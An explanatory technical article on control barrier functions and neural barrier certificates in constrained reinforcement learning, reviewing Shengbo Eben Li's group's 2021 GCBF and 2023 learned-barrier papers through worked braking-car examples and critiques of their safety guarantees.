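# Shengbo Eben Li's group on control barrier functions and neural barrier certificates in reinforcement learning

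## What a barrier function guarantees and what it requires

A control barrier function is used to prove that a machine stays out of forbidden states. It assigns a number to every state, and as long as the controller keeps that number from rising too fast, the machine never enters a forbidden state. Ames and colleagues proposed the idea for continuous time in 2014, and Agrawal and Sreenath extended it to discrete time steps in 2017. Control engineers mostly write these functions by hand, for machines whose equations they know. Newer work combines them with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a machine by trial and error.

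Shengbo Eben Li has been a full professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2020 and works on autonomous vehicles, robotics and reinforcement learning, according to the university's profile *Shengbo Eben LI*. His group trains neural networks to drive, and in 2024 it completed China's first open-road test of an end-to-end driving model built wholly from neural networks, as Gasgoo reported in *Tsinghua University Professor* (2026). Students and collaborators led the group's two central papers on barrier functions, from 2021 and 2023, and Li is the corresponding author of both.

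### Average cost and single collisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state, takes an action, and receives a reward along with the next state. Its policy maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the reward collected over time. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Li co-authored, uses the example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance d and the speed v, the action is the acceleration a, and the reward at each step is −a², so gentler driving gets a higher reward. If this reward is the only consideration, the best policy never brakes and the car hits the obstacle.

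The usual remedy is to assign a cost to unsafe behaviour and keep the expected total cost of an episode (one complete run of the task) within a budget. This formulation is called a constrained Markov decision process, and it is the standard form of constrained reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that it limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a budget of 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10, well within the budget. If a cost of 100 represents a collision, the policy crashes in one episode out of ten and still satisfies the constraint.

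Trained policies show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming ran constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm, on a simulated navigation task with that budget of 25. The mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of the episodes averaged 139. Better training would not fix this, because even an optimal solution to the expected-cost problem can include individual trajectories that break the limit, as Boyang Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) note in *Safe Score Matching*. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the formulation limits the average cost over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations.

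A stepwise constraint does away with the averaging. Let h be a number computed from the state x, with h ≤ 0 for an allowed state and h > 0 for a violation. The requirement is then

h(x_t) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, …

For the car, h = −d, so the distance may never become negative. The difference, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) states it, is that a lower cost at one step can no longer offset an excess at another. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) calls such constraints essential for autonomous driving and robot manipulation.

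Yang and colleagues point out that a cumulative constraint becomes a stepwise one when its budget is exactly zero, since costs are never negative and each must then be zero. But the cost in such problems is typically a yes-or-no signal for a violation, so unlike the function h, it doesn't measure how close the car came to one.

### Clear of the obstacle and already unable to stop

Satisfying h ≤ 0 at the present moment is not much of an achievement. The car in the tutorial moves in steps of 0.1 seconds:

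d′ = d − 0.1v  
v′ = v + 0.1a, with a between −10 and 0 m/s²

Here d′ and v′ are the distance and speed one step later. A car 4 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s has h = −4, so it satisfies the constraint, but it can't avoid a crash. Full braking takes 1 m/s off its speed at each step, so it covers 1.0 m, then 0.9 m, then 0.8 m, and so on, and needs 5.5 m to stop. It reaches the obstacle after half a second, still moving at 5 m/s.

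The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which it satisfies h ≤ 0 at every future step. A policy that brakes late or weakly has a small feasible region. The maximum feasible region contains every state from which at least one policy can satisfy the constraint forever. The group's later theory deals with how close a barrier function can come to this region.

A set is forward invariant under a policy if the system, once inside, never leaves. If every state in a forward invariant set also satisfies the constraint h ≤ 0, the policy is safe from anywhere in the set. Instead of checking infinitely many future steps, we can check that for each state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

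### The barrier condition

Barrier functions turn the one-step question into an inequality. In the definition that Yang and colleagues use, a function B of the state is a control barrier function if it has two properties:

1. B(x) > 0 at every state x where h(x) > 0.
2. At every state x, some available action leads to a next state x′ with B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x).

The rate coefficient α is a number between 0 and 1. (Yang and colleagues allow a strictly increasing function of B in its place, under a similar bound.) By the first property, the set B ≤ 0 contains no violating state. The inequality in the second property is the barrier condition, and it limits how fast B may climb towards zero. The proof that the system never leaves the set takes two lines:

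If B(x_t) ≤ 0 and the barrier condition holds, then B(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − α)B(x_t) ≤ 0, because 1 − α is not negative. Repeating the step gives B(x_{t+i}) ≤ (1 − α)^i B(x_t) ≤ 0 for every i, so h(x_{t+i}) ≤ 0.

The proof requires that the system start inside the set and that the barrier condition hold at every state in the set. It does not depend on what happens outside the set. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the same proof for the special case in which h itself serves as B.

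That special case fails for the braking car. The next distance, d − 0.1v, does not depend on a, so a condition on the next value of h does not limit the braking. An action takes two steps to affect the distance (control engineers say that h has relative degree two). The group's 2021 work deals with this delay. The other solution is to include the speed in B.

The notation and terminology in this literature can confuse newcomers. Many authors, including Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, write the safe set as h ≥ 0, which reverses all the inequalities. The term "barrier certificate" comes from verification, where an engineer takes a system with no decisions left to make and looks for a function proving that it never reaches the forbidden states. Ma and colleagues remark that this work initially had nothing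 to do with controlled invariance. A control barrier function applies when a controller can choose actions. It requires only that some available action satisfy the inequality, and the controller then has to pick one that does. Li's group kept the older term in the title of its 2023 paper on barriers learned from data.

### The braking car worked through

For the car, Yang and colleagues write the barrier by hand as

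B = −d + kv²

with k > 0 a parameter to choose. The square comes from kinematics, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At a constant 10 m/s² it is v²/20, which suggests k = 0.05. They set α = 0.1.

Take d = 10 m and v = 10 m/s. With k = 0.05, B = −10 + 5 = −5, so the state lies well inside the set. The barrier condition allows a next value of at most 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. The next distance is 9 m whatever the driver does, so the condition reads

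−9 + 0.05(10 + 0.1a)² ≤ −4.5

and this gives 10 + 0.1a ≤ √90 ≈ 9.49. The car must brake at about 5.1 m/s² or harder, immediately.

The car does not have to brake yet to stop in time. It could hold its speed for another 0.4 seconds, brake fully from 6 m, and stop with half a metre to spare. It brakes early because of the rate limit. With α = 0.2 the bound would be −4, which coasting meets exactly, so the car would not need to brake at this step. A larger α lets the system approach the boundary faster, while a small one makes it slow down early and gradually. If the car brakes only as hard as α = 0.1 requires, the deceleration rises from 5.1 to about 6.3 m/s² and then falls, and the car never needs its full braking power.

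The choice of k matters more. With k = 0.5 the same state has B = −10 + 50 = +40, far outside the set, because the barrier requires 50 m of clear road at 10 m/s. The car has 10 m and needs only 5.5 m to stop. Yang and colleagues saw the effect when they controlled the car with model predictive control, which computes a new plan at every step. With k = 0.5 the car slowed down at once, while with k = 0.05 it held its speed for some time first. Both behaviours are safe, but a controller that treats most of the road as forbidden is not very useful.

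### What the guarantee needs

The proof is short because it assumes a good deal. Four things have to be true before it applies to an actual controller.

To be valid, B must first be positive at every violating state. This is easy to check for a formula like −d + kv², since a negative d makes B positive. It is harder to check for a function fitted to data, because the condition covers infinitely many states and the data contain only a few of them. Guerrier and colleagues list among the method's main limitations that a suitable function is difficult to construct and that nobody knows in advance how large the safe set could be.

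At every state in the set, some action within the machine's limits must satisfy the barrier condition. Yang and colleagues say that they chose α = 0.1 empirically and did not verify this requirement. With k = 0.05, it fails by a small margin. Under full braking (a = −10), B′ = B + 0.05 at any speed of 1 m/s or more, so no allowed action satisfies the condition once B exceeds −0.5. A car at 5 m and 10 m/s has B = 0 and counts as safe, yet it needs 5.5 m to stop. The formula v²/20 is correct for continuous time, but the 0.1-second steps add a little to the stopping distance. Adding one step of travel to the barrier, so that B = −d + 0.05v² + 0.1v, fixes this, because full braking (or, below 1 m/s, braking to a halt) then never raises B. The error is half a metre in a toy problem with two state variables and known equations, and it would be much harder to notice in a larger problem.

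If no admissible action satisfies the barrier condition, a weaker guarantee may still hold. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) let the controller miss the condition by an amount ε, at a heavy penalty. They prove that the state then stays in an enlarged set, bounded by B = ε/α instead of B = 0, provided that the shortfall never exceeds ε anywhere in that set. The enlarged set can include states that violate the safety constraints.

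The prediction of the next state has to be correct. Suppose the car at 10 m and 10 m/s commands 5.1 m/s² but a wet road yields only 4. The next speed is 9.6 m/s and B is about −4.39, above the permitted −4.5, even though the on-board calculation shows the condition as satisfied. A controller without an exact model needs some other proof about the next state. Cheng and colleagues model the part of the motion that their equations miss with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts an error band around each prediction. They require the condition to hold across the whole band, so their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the true value lies outside the band.

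Finally, the policy has to satisfy the condition everywhere in the set. The definition of a control barrier function guarantees only that a suitable action exists. Cheng and colleagues enforce the choice during operation by solving a small optimisation problem at each step that corrects the learned action as little as possible. Li's group mostly trains the policy to satisfy the condition by itself, which happens gradually. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the braking car with k = 0.05, the early trajectories were either very cautious or infeasible, and good behaviour came only after thousands of iterations. Boyang Li and colleagues similarly caution that their method's invariance holds for exact functions, which the learned version only approximates. A network can satisfy the barrier condition at every state in its training data but violate it at a state in between, and the proof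 does not cover what happens after that.

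## 2021: a hand-written barrier and a known vehicle model

A barrier like −d + kv² works for the braking car because its designer knew how braking distance depends on speed. Nobody has such a formula ready for a car among eight others at an intersection. In 2021 Li's group tried the simpler approach of keeping the constraint function h as the barrier and looking further ahead in time.

The idea appeared in February 2021 in the paper by Ma and colleagues on receding horizon control, also called model predictive control. Engineers usually require h ≤ 0 at every predicted step of each new plan. Ma and colleagues wanted to replace these constraints with a single inequality.

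### Looking m steps ahead

An action takes m steps to affect h, where m is the relative degree. For the braking car m = 2, and the distance two steps from now is

d″ = d − 0.2v − 0.01a

The generalized control barrier function (GCBF) condition compares h now with h after m steps:

h(x_{t+m}) ≤ (1 − α)^m h(x_t)

With m = 1, this is the ordinary barrier condition with h in place of B. With m = 2, h = −d and α = 0.3, the condition for the car becomes d″ ≥ 0.49d, so the car may use up at most 51% of its remaining distance in two steps.

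Ma and colleagues prove that the set h ≤ 0 is forward invariant if a policy satisfies this condition at every state and if h ≤ 0 also holds at the first m − 1 steps after the start. The proof runs the earlier invariance argument along m separate chains. With m = 2, the condition links step 0 to steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, and it links step 1 to steps 3, 5 and 7. If h is not positive at steps 0 and 1, it can't become positive anywhere along either chain. For general m and any i ≥ m,

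h(x_{t+i}) ≤ (1 − α)^(i−s) h(x_{t+s}) ≤ 0

where s is the remainder when i is divided by m.

In a simulated cruise-control task, replacing 50 pointwise constraints with one such constraint cut computing time by 14 to 23%, depending on the solver. It also made the controller rely less on long predictions. The 50-step plan often depended on a guess about the leading car's acceleration four seconds later, while the GCBF constraint applied only two steps ahead.

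### A car that meets the condition and can't stop

The guarantee assumes that the controller has an exact model of the system, that h ≤ 0 holds during the first m − 1 steps, and that the constrained set h ≤ 0 can itself be made invariant.

Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, objected to the assumption about the first steps because it holds only from some starting states. For example, a car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s has h = −1 and hits it within one step, whatever the driver does. (The Li in this paper is Zhongyu Li of Berkeley, not Shengbo Eben Li.)

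The invariance assumption is the more serious problem. Ma and colleagues remark that it "usually does not hold", and defend the condition because it enlarges the feasible region in practice. The assumption fails for the braking car, because the set d ≥ 0 includes cars moving far too fast to stop. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a function like −d a candidate barrier, and reserves "control barrier function" for one that has been verified under the machine's real input limits. A better choice of α can't turn this candidate into a valid barrier. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, prove for continuous time that if no allowed control can make a set invariant, no function representing that set is a valid barrier, whatever the choice of α. The engineer then has to use a smaller set or fit stronger brakes.

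The toy car shows how far the condition can be from actual safety. Under full braking, d″ = d − 0.2v + 0.1. Take α = 0.3 again, and put the car at 10 m and 26 m/s:

d″ = 10 − 5.2 + 0.1 = 4.9, and 0.49 × 10 = 4.9

The condition is just met, but the car needs 0.1 × (26 + 25 + … + 1) = 35.1 m to stop. One step later, it is 7.4 m away at 25 m/s. Full braking then gives d″ = 2.5, but the condition requires 3.63, so no allowed action satisfies it. The car hits the obstacle at 22 m/s, about 0.4 seconds after the start.

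The condition can also fail when the car is able to stop in time. At 1.6 m and 5 m/s, full braking gives d″ = 0.7, less than the required 0.784, but the car stops in 1.5 m, with 10 cm to spare.

Both errors occur because the distance the GCBF condition requires grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. With α = 0.3, the two curves cross at about 6 m/s. Above that speed, the condition allows cars that can't stop in time, and over most of the range below it, the condition rules out some that can.

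A much smaller α helps. With α = 0.01, the value in the cruise-control test, if the toy car meets the condition at one step, it can always meet it at the next, for any speed up to about 50 m/s. But at 5 m/s the car must then keep about 45 m away from an obstacle that it could avoid from 1.5 m.

Simulations by other researchers support this. Kim tested a controller that required only that a robot with inertia be clear of obstacles two steps ahead, which amounts to the GCBF condition with m = 2 and α = 1 (the 2021 theorem allows α = 1). The robot collided in 87 to 93% of trials, depending on the speed limit, and the solver never failed to find a solution. The test was harsh because each step lasted 0.01 seconds, so the controller looked only 0.02 seconds ahead.

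Zeng and colleagues tested the GCBF controller itself, with less extreme settings and a constraint of relative degree three. It could start from more states than a controller with a barrier constraint at every predicted step. But with α at 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 it could no longer find a solution after about five seconds, and with α at 0.05 it had none at the start. They rated its safety "weak" in a comparison that favoured their own method. These results fit the group's later theory, in which Yang and colleagues prove that weaker constraints, or constraints on fewer predicted steps, confine the future trajectory less.

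### The training algorithm

Later in 2021, the group applied the condition to reinforcement learning. In *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, a paper for that year's IROS robotics conference, Ma, Chen and colleagues trained a policy network to satisfy the condition, so that the car would not have to solve a constrained planning problem while driving.

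Their algorithm draws on two earlier ones, which also served as baselines. One is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed for problems with a budget on the expected total cost. CPO is model-free: it learns about costs by incurring them. Each update changes the policy only slightly, and Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost afterwards is at most

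budget + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the update, γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the expected cost at the worst state. The bound is loose, since the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

The model-based baseline comes from Li's own group. *Deep adaptive dynamic programming for nonaffine nonlinear optimal control problem* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used known equations of motion to predict the next states and imposed the constraint separately at every predicted step. The 2021 comparison used ten steps. Ma and colleagues argued that predictions that far ahead become inaccurate and that each update uses too much data.

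Their own algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy drives in the simulator and collects states.
2. From these states, the vehicle model predicts m steps ahead (three in the experiments). The algorithm computes the predicted h and how it would change with each parameter of the policy network. A shorter prediction would be useless, as the paper proves, because the action would not yet affect h and the gradient would be zero.
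3. The algorithm looks for a change Δθ in the network's parameters that improves the expected return and satisfies the GCBF condition. Since the exact problem is too hard for a large network, it replaces the return and the constraint by straight-line approximations around the current policy. These are accurate only nearby, so the change must stay within a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update.
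4. If no change within the trust region satisfies the approximate constraint, the algorithm makes a recovery update. It ignores the return and moves in the direction that reduces the predicted h.
5. A second network, the critic, updates its estimate of the return beyond the predicted steps.

In symbols, step 3 minimizes gᵀΔθ subject to z + CᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ. Here g is the gradient of the objective, written as a quantity to minimize, and z is the amount by which the predicted h currently exceeds its permitted value. C contains the gradients of the constraints, and H measures how strongly a change in parameters alters the policy. The trust-region step and the recovery update follow CPO, but the constraint inside them is new.

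The constraint also changes between the theorem and the algorithm. The theorem requires the GCBF condition at every state, but the training problem imposes it on an expected value. The formula averages the predicted h over the policy's actions, and the gradient in the paper's appendix also averages over sampled states. Large safety margins at most states can then offset dangerous violations at a few, just as safe episodes can offset a collision under a limit on expected cost. Here the average covers only three steps, which is an improvement, but the proof still requires the condition to hold at every state.

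The pseudocode also lists a feasible policy as its starting point. A network with random parameters will rarely be one.

### Loosening the condition when it fails

Ma and colleagues worried that a strict condition would leave the algorithm without a solution too often and force it into repeated recovery updates. So they added a version that adjusts α during training. It estimates ξ, the average amount by which trajectories exceed the GCBF constraint. If ξ is above a tolerance of 0.3, then

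α ← α + βξ, with β = 0.001

The rule thus responds to predicted violations by loosening the condition. As printed, it never lowers α again.

This can help the optimizer when the condition is stricter than necessary for safety, as it was for the car at 1.6 m. It can't help when a collision is already unavoidable. In the 26 m/s example, one step after the start, raising α from 0.3 to 0.42 makes the condition satisfiable again. One step after that, α has to reach 0.80. At the following step no permitted α is enough, because the car will be past the obstacle two steps later even under full braking. The group's rule acts between training updates and not while the car is driving, but it also makes the inequality easier to satisfy without making the brakes any stronger.

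Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a continuous-time vehicle with limited acceleration. They doubled the rate coefficient as soon as their controller had no solution. This restored a solution for a while, but the vehicle still left the permitted region. In Kim's simulations with a related barrier for delayed constraints, the two lowest rate settings produced no collisions at any speed limit, while the highest produced collisions in 50 to 82% of trials.

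### The simulated intersection

The main experiment used a simulated two-way, six-lane intersection with random traffic. The learning car had to follow a reference path left, straight ahead or right without hitting other vehicles or the road edge. Its state had 41 dimensions: six for its own motion, three for its deviation from the path, and four for each of eight surrounding vehicles. The policy chose the steering angle and acceleration.

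The algorithm used a standard bicycle model for its own car, which treats the wheels on each axle as one. It predicted that every other vehicle would keep its speed and continue straight or along an arc, and the traffic simulator supplied each vehicle's intended direction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neither model is perfect, so the theorem's assumption of an exact model did not hold here either.

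All four methods trained for up to 2 million interactions with the simulator. The violation score is the total amount, over an episode, by which the squared distances between vehicles fall below the squared safe distance. It is not a collision rate. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Method | Constraint | Average violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF, adaptive α | Three steps ahead, α starting at 0.1 | 0.169 | −1.052 |
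| GCBF, fixed α | Three steps ahead, α = 0.3 | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Model-based baseline (Duan and colleagues) | Each of ten predicted steps | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| CPO (Achiam and colleagues) | Expected total cost | 0.646 | −0.735 |

The paper's headline figure, 73.83% less violation, compares the adaptive version, which scored best of the four, with CPO, which scored worst. The lower figure, 24.14%, compares the fixed version with the model-based baseline. The adaptive version cut violation by about 66% relative to that baseline.

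The fixed version is the clearer success because it had less violation than the model-based baseline and a slightly better return. The adaptive version had by far the lowest violation but also the worst return, about 43% further from zero than CPO's. Ma and colleagues describe the change in return as reasonable, which may well be right for a car.

It is harder to say why the adaptive version did so well, because it differed from the fixed version in both its updating rule and its starting value of α. It started at α = 0.1, which lets the margin to the boundary shrink by at most 27% in three steps, compared with 66% at the fixed version's 0.3. The rule also changes α slowly. A predicted excess of 0.3 adds just 0.0003 to α, so reaching 0.3 would take several hundred such updates. Some of the improvement may therefore come from starting with a stricter condition. The table doesn't include a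 run with α fixed at 0.1, which would have settled this.

The paper also reports a 3.36-fold gain in efficiency over the model-based baseline. This figure compares how many interactions each method needed before its average return reached −20, −10 and −5. Final returns were around −1, so it describes the early and middle part of training. The gain is close to the ratio of prediction lengths, ten steps to three, though that may be a coincidence.

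### Nine cases on a real car

The group then put the trained policy on a Changan CS55, a production SUV, with an industrial computer on board. Test regulations ruled out a large intersection, so they used a two-lane one. A digital twin, a simulation running in parallel with the real car, generated virtual traffic and placed the car in it.

Ma and colleagues selected nine cases, three for each direction of travel. The car slowed in six, left its reference path to get around another vehicle in four, stopped and waited in two, and accelerated in one. (Some cases involved more than one manoeuvre.) They present this as evidence that the policy had learned several ways to avoid a collision.

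The test exposed the policy to a real car's steering, brakes and delays, which the bicycle model only approximates, but not to camera errors in estimating distance or drivers who do something unexpected. The paper lists the manoeuvres in these runs but gives no violation scores. Even with scores, nine selected cases would give little evidence about rare failures.

### The claim and the admission

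The paper lists as a contribution that a policy can be learned "without violating actual safety constraints". But its conclusion acknowledges that violations still happened, and the table shows them even for the best version, which scored 0.169. The claim is false for the constraints in the training problem, though it makes some sense if "actual" refers to physical cars, because the training violations happened in a simulator.

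Ma and colleagues blame the straight-line approximations used in step 3 and propose a better optimization method as future work. They also list their static prediction of the surrounding vehicles as a limitation and suggest planning for the worst case instead. Both explanations are plausible, but neither mentions the assumption that the February paper had already said usually fails. Even with an exact solver and a perfect traffic forecast, the car at 10 m and 26 m/s would satisfy the condition and still be unable to stop in time.

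## 2022 to 2023: a barrier learned from data without a model

The 2021 algorithm required a barrier function and equations that predict the next state, and engineers often have neither. Using h as the barrier avoided the search for a better function, but it classified some states as safe when the car could no longer stop in time.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* that the two problems are connected. Methods that learn a barrier usually assume a known model or a working controller, while methods that learn a controller usually assume a valid barrier. This leaves no starting point for an unfamiliar machine, for which none of these is available.

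### A safety index with adjustable parameters

Learning from collisions alone has a problem of its own. Many model-free algorithms penalize an action only after it has caused a violation. A policy that stopped making mistakes would receive no more penalties and would lose what it had learned about danger, as Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out. They wanted a signal that changes before anything goes wrong, and used a safety index φ:

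φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − kḋ

Here d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min is the smallest permitted distance, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the machine approaches. The designer chooses the positive numbers σ, n and k. The policy must then satisfy

φ(s′) < max{φ(s) − η, 0}

where s′ is the state after s. If φ is at or below zero, it has to be below zero at the next step. If it is above zero, it has to fall by more than η per step until it is below zero. This is close to a barrier condition with α = 1, because it doesn't slow the approach to the boundary.

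The algorithm needs no equations of motion. Each recorded transition contains φ before and after an action, and a network learns from these records how far an action in a given state would exceed the limit. The trained policies had no violations in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot-navigation tasks, or in simulated driving with a real vehicle controller in the loop. But a person still had to choose σ, n and k so that a suitable action always existed.

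The joint-synthesis paper, presented at a 2022 conference, learns these three numbers together with the policy. The braking car shows what there is to learn. With d_min = 0, the index is σ − d^n + kv. If n = 1, the required distance grows in proportion to speed, which was the trouble with the GCBF condition. If n = 0.5 and σ = k = √0.05 (about 0.22), φ ≤ 0 means

d ≥ 0.05(v + 1)²

At 10 m/s this requires 6.05 m, which is more than the 5.5 m the car needs to stop. Full braking always keeps the car inside this set, so these values give a usable barrier.

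To find such values from data, Ma and colleagues penalize increases in φ beyond the limit. Their loss is the average, over sampled states, of

max{0, φ(s′) − max{φ(s) − η, 0}}

The outer maximum discards negative values, so a margin at one state can't offset a violation at another, although it could in the 2021 training problem.

The policy is trained with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on exceeding the limit. A network sets a separate price λ(s) for each state, and the policy minimizes the average of

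−v(s) + λ(s)(φ(s′) − max{φ(s) − η, 0})

where v(s) is the expected return. The price rises wherever the policy keeps exceeding the limit. At a state where no action can satisfy it, the price would rise forever, so the algorithm caps it. What remains of the penalty then comes from these hopeless states, and the way to reduce it is to change σ, n and k. The policy learns fastest and the index slowest, so that the index responds to a policy that has nearly settled.

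Ma and colleagues prove that this process converges to a local optimum, given suitable learning rates, bounded states and actions, and smooth networks. They describe the result as a valid safety certificate, but the loss at a local optimum could be above zero, in which case some states would have no action that satisfies the limit.

In Safety Gym, over five training runs per task, the learned index was the only method tested that reached zero violations in every environment. Three standard algorithms, including CPO, didn't reach zero in any environment, even with a cost limit of zero. A hand-chosen index failed in the environments with larger obstacles, and the plain distance constraint did worst.

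Ma and colleagues also compared the learned safe set with the maximum feasible region, computed numerically, in a simple collision-avoidance task. In the slices they plotted, the learned set lay inside that region, while the set defined by the hand-chosen index they started from included states where a collision was unavoidable. The learned set was smaller than it could have been, partly because a formula with three parameters can take only certain shapes. They proposed trying neural networks next.

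### A neural network as the barrier

In 2023, Yang, Jiang and colleagues in the group published *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*. The paper replaces the barrier formula with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs B, so the designer no longer has to guess the shape of the safe set. Training minimizes violations of the barrier properties on transitions that the policy collects.

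A generic loss of this kind, which may differ from the paper's in its margins and weights, has three parts:

- At a violating state, the penalty is max{0, −B(x)}, which pushes B above zero. (In practice, a small margin keeps B from settling at exactly zero.)
- At a state labelled safe, the penalty is max{0, B(x)}, which pushes B to zero or below. Without it, the network could call every state unsafe.
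- For each transition, the penalty is max{0, B(x′) − (1 − α)B(x)}, which enforces the barrier condition.

The labels in the second part must be chosen carefully. If a car that is already too close to stop is labeled safe because h ≤ 0, the second penalty pushes B down while the third pushes it up. In *NLBAC*, an Oxford-led paper on a related method, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) call neural barrier certificates promising for reducing violations but criticize many of them for needing precise safety labels. They say the 2023 paper takes its labels from human demonstrations, which can be rough, but Yang's abstract mentions only data collected by the policy.

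In this invented example, the toy car coasts into the obstacle at 10 m/s, α is 0.1, and a half-trained network gives the values of B below.

| Step | Distance | B | Highest value the condition allows | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 m | −1.00 | (start) | (start) |
| 1 | 1.5 m | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 m | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 m | 0.60 | −0.729 | 1.329 |

The network correctly classifies the collision at step 3 as unsafe, so the first penalty is zero. The second is also zero because no state on this drive should be labeled safe. The third is the average (0 + 0 + 1.329)/3 = 0.443, so the total loss is 0.443.

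All of the loss comes from the last transition. The network classifies the car as safe at steps 0 and 1, and the loss does not yet penalize this, although the car was already too close to stop. The transition from step 1 to step 2 breaks the condition only after training raises B at step 2. Training then corrects the earlier steps one at a time, moving backward.

### Looking several steps ahead again

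Yang and colleagues therefore extend the condition to several steps. Applying the one-step condition n times in a row gives

B(x_{t+n}) ≤ (1 − α)^n B(x_t)

With n = 3, the limit at step 3 of the invented drive is 0.729 × (−1.00) = −0.729. The excess is again 1.329, but it is now assigned to step 0, so the network learns immediately that the car was in danger at that step.

This is the 2021 condition with the learned B in place of h, but the number of steps is now a setting for the learning algorithm, which Yang and colleagues describe as a balance between bias and variance. With a short horizon, the loss mostly compares the network's output with its own output one step later, so early errors reinforce each other (bias). With a long horizon, the loss depends more on what happened in the recorded drive, which depends on every action in between. Some of those actions are random exploration,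 so two drives from the same state can push the network's output in opposite directions (variance). Yang and colleagues report that the multi-step loss improved both safety and performance.

The longer condition gives a weaker guarantee, because a function can satisfy the three-step inequality from step 0 to step 3 and still rise above zero at step 1. As in 2021, the proof therefore also needs a check on the first few states.

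### Changing the policy without a model

The barrier network can learn from old drives, but the policy has to improve on them, and there are no vehicle equations to predict what a different action would do. Yang and colleagues instead put an importance-sampling weight into the policy's constraint. For a single recorded action a in state x, such a weight is

w = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

which is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Suppose the old policy braked hard in 20% of its visits to some state, and the new one would do so in 60%. Each recorded case of hard braking then counts three times. The algorithm can thus estimate how often the new policy would break the barrier condition without predicting a single next state.

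The estimate works only for actions that the old policy tried. If that policy never braked hard, the data contain no hard-braking transitions to reweight. Long sequences are also difficult, because reweighting all of their actions means multiplying the ratios, and a ratio of 1.5 at each of ten steps gives a weight of about 58. A few drives would then dominate the average, which is another reason to keep n moderate.

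### Near-zero violations

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance in Safety Gym, and driving in the MetaDrive simulator. They claim "near-zero constraint violations" and high performance compared to the baselines, and report that the learned barriers "successfully identify the feasible regions on multiple tasks".

"Near-zero" violations is a weaker claim than the zero violations the group had reported for its safety indices, and the difference matters for a stepwise constraint, which must hold at every step. However, the tasks were not all the same, and the new method required less manual design.

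The claim about feasible regions is the more interesting one, because a policy can avoid collisions in tests even if its barrier is wrong. The project page shows learned barriers for the classic control tasks and Safety Gym, and training curves and example scenarios for MetaDrive. Comparing a learned region with the true one is easiest with two state variables, where one can calculate the true region on a grid. In a larger problem, a plot shows only a slice of the state space, and the barrier could be wrong elsewhere.

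### Why a low loss is not a proof

Even on the recorded data, the average loss can be low despite a serious failure. If 10,000 transitions have a mean excess of 0.001, one transition could have an excess of 10 and the rest none.

A loss of exactly zero shows that the condition holds at the samples, but the invariance proof also needs it to hold at the states between them. *Data-Driven Safe Policy Optimization for Black-Box Dynamical Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), shows what is required to cover those states. The condition must hold at every sample with a margin γ, the amount by which it holds must change no faster than some known rate L as the state changes, and every state in the region must lie within γ/L of a sample. The margin can then shrink by at most γ between a state and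 its nearest sample, so the condition holds throughout the region.

This argument is sound, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose γ = 0.1, L = 2 and each state variable has a range of 10. Every state must then be within 0.05 of a sample in each variable, which takes 100 values per variable. That is 10,000 samples for two variables and 10^82 for the 41 variables in the group's 2021 intersection task. The states a policy visits while driving also don't form an even grid, and a good policy rarely visits the dangerous states near the boundary.

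In a paper first published online in December 2023, Zhang and colleagues write that the 2023 method and one other learned-barrier method "still lack provable safety". The criticism is fair, and the 2023 abstract doesn't claim a proof. Zhang and colleagues call their own algorithm provably safe, but it reached a safety rate of "over 95%" in tests, so a theorem about a barrier doesn't ensure that the complete system meets the theorem's assumptions. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) uses a different approach and adds a probabilistic guarantee that extends from sampled trajectories to unseen ones.

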